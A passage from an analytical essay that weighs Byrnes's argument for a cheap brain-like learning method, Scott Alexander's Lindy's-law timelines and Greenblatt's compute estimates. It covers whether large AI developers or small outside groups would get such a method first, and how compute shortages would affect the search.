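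If the first working brain-like method needed up to ten times as much compute as its best form, it would need up to about 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. But Byrnes also allows that a careless early program might run 20 times slower than a well-tuned one. With both factors at their highest, the first version would need 200 times as much compute as a mature one, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 40% of Grok 4's total. Byrnes expects researchers to fix the obvious inefficiencies while the method is still obscure. That is reasonable if the method fits on a few chips, but doubtful if it looks good only at a large scale, which the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs suggests can happen.

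### How soon someone might find it

Byrnes admits that it is rare for a very profitable technology to appear suddenly when it could have existed years earlier, but he gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved question in mathematics with a $1 million prize. Its proof might be short, even though no one has found it.

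In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long the next major AI advance will take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The Transformer was nine years old, so the next advance as large should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was sixteen years old, so an advance of that size should take about sixteen.

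In the simplest form of the law, something that has lasted T years has a chance of x / (T + x) of ending within the next x years. The chance reaches 25% when x is a third of T, which is three years for an advance like the Transformer and about five for one like deep learning, as Alexander says. The same formula gives a 53% chance of an advance like the Transformer within ten years, and a 38% chance of one like deep learning. Alexander thinks the real wait should be shorter because there are now far more AI researchers, and AI will increasingly help them.

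The law doesn't account for how close researchers are to an advance, so it is only a starting point. An advance as important as the Transformer need not be brain-like or cheap, so these percentages are closer to an upper limit on the chance of Byrnes's method, unless the extra researchers make a large difference.

Some readers of Byrnes's essay were more pessimistic. One saw no reason to expect anyone to find the brain's core algorithm within ten years if language models fizzled, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found it. Another replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford experiments at the scale of a human lifetime. By his estimate, 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. He didn't think this alone justified odds above about 25% of finding the algorithm within ten years, but he thought the help language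 models could provide made the case stronger.

Language models might also find the new method themselves. Byrnes expects them to help, but only in the way programming tools and search engines do. Anthropic's experience by late 2026 suggests that this understates their usefulness, though its staff still described AI mainly as an assistant. METR's speedrun test is less encouraging, because the agents soon ran out of ideas. A new learning algorithm is probably much harder to find than another 1% speedup, and the agents would learn little from failed experiments.

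If language models found the method, their developers would probably have it first, since they have the strongest models and can run the most copies. It would then be hard to say a cheaper rival had overtaken them.

### Whether the large developers would adopt it first

Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree that runs from neural networks (1950s) through multi-layer networks (1967), modern deep learning (about 2010) and the Transformer (2017) to long chains of thought (2024). He expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. He notes that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks AGI could come from deep learning without them. Gary Marcus, another critic, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. On this view, a new method would still use much of what the large companies already have, including their chips,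 training software and staff who know how to use both.

He also expects companies to stay with language models as long as more compute makes them better. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already knew. He notes that it took five years to get from the Transformer to ChatGPT, but says most of that time went into scaling up, which the companies have now done. They could almost immediately give a new method enough compute to train a brain-sized model.

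Events in late 2024 give Alexander some support. When larger pretraining runs disappointed, OpenAI already had reasoning models ready to scale. But these were an addition to language models, so they were easy to adopt. A method that learned in a completely different way might need new software and different experts, and expecting companies to adopt it within a few months could be optimistic. Alexander's argument also leaves room for outsiders. If the large companies ignore other methods while scaling works, a small group could develop one without much competition, as long as it didn't need the companies' chips.

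Greenblatt thinks the new method and language models would mix. Developers could combine an early brain-like algorithm with large amounts of human text, which would make it useful sooner and spread its improvement over a longer period. Byrnes disagrees. He argues that if a device in someone's head made her repeat whatever she heard other people say in the same situation, it would get in the way of understanding them, though he thinks learning to predict what they will say helps. Greenblatt replies that the name for this doesn't matter, as long as human data helps the system through the range of human ability. He adds that engineers don't have to copy the brain's limits and could give the algorithm far more text than any person reads.

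Neither Byrnes nor Greenblatt can test the algorithm in question, because it doesn't exist. The best available comparison is Go. One version of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best human player to better than the best in 25 hours of training. This fits Byrnes's expectation of a sudden jump. But Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers used the right model size at each stage. He also notes that it took years of work to get computers through the human range at Go, and that programs trained on human games were already strong before AlphaGo Zero.

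Even Greenblatt's higher figure, 300 times as much compute, wouldn't slow a company with enough chips. If the method reached the level of a skilled person with 10^24 FLOP, 300 times that would be 3 × 10^26, less than Grok 4's training used. A company with xAI's chips could cover the whole range in one run, while a small group with ten H100s would need nearly 1,000 years. If the skilled level took only 10^22 FLOP, the small group would need nearly ten years. Outsiders have a better chance if the method needs less compute, but the large developers keep an advantage as long as extra compute still helps.

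The companies with the most chips would also find it easy to learn about the method. Byrnes expects the important work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code, so anyone could copy it. To stay ahead, an outsider would have to keep the method secret or improve it faster than larger competitors could. Improving it faster is possible on Byrnes's account, because the last stage might take only weeks.

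### How a compute squeeze would affect the search

Limits on compute could slow the search for alternatives as well as the growth of language models. In a *Linkpost* on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIT researchers summarise Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most gains in pretraining efficiency over the last decade came from innovations that help more at larger scale. They suggest that growth in compute may be the main driver of what looks like algorithmic progress. If brain-like methods also help more at larger scale, researchers with a few chips might test a good idea, see no benefit and drop it.

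Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* discusses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as a case of progress with limited hardware. The model's final training run used 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 used 31 million hours on the more powerful H100. Better algorithms helped DeepSeek do well with an eleventh of the chip time, but according to Epoch AI, the innovations that helped most work best at scale. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals but far more than a university laboratory.

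Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that trying to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute would probably not work. As Davidson argued, though, a compute shortage would slow any progress that depends on scale, including progress on replacements for language models.

The effect also depends on why compute is short. If demand for chips exceeds supply, as it did for much of 2026, companies will use most of them for paying customers and proven models, and experimental methods will have to wait. If investors stop funding larger runs, chips could become cheap to rent. Researchers with unusual ideas might then get more of them, though they would also find it harder to raise money.

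Byrnes expects his method to need so little compute that limits on compute growth would slow language models but barely affect it. If early versions need as much compute as Greenblatt thinks, the same limits would delay both, and language models would start far ahead.
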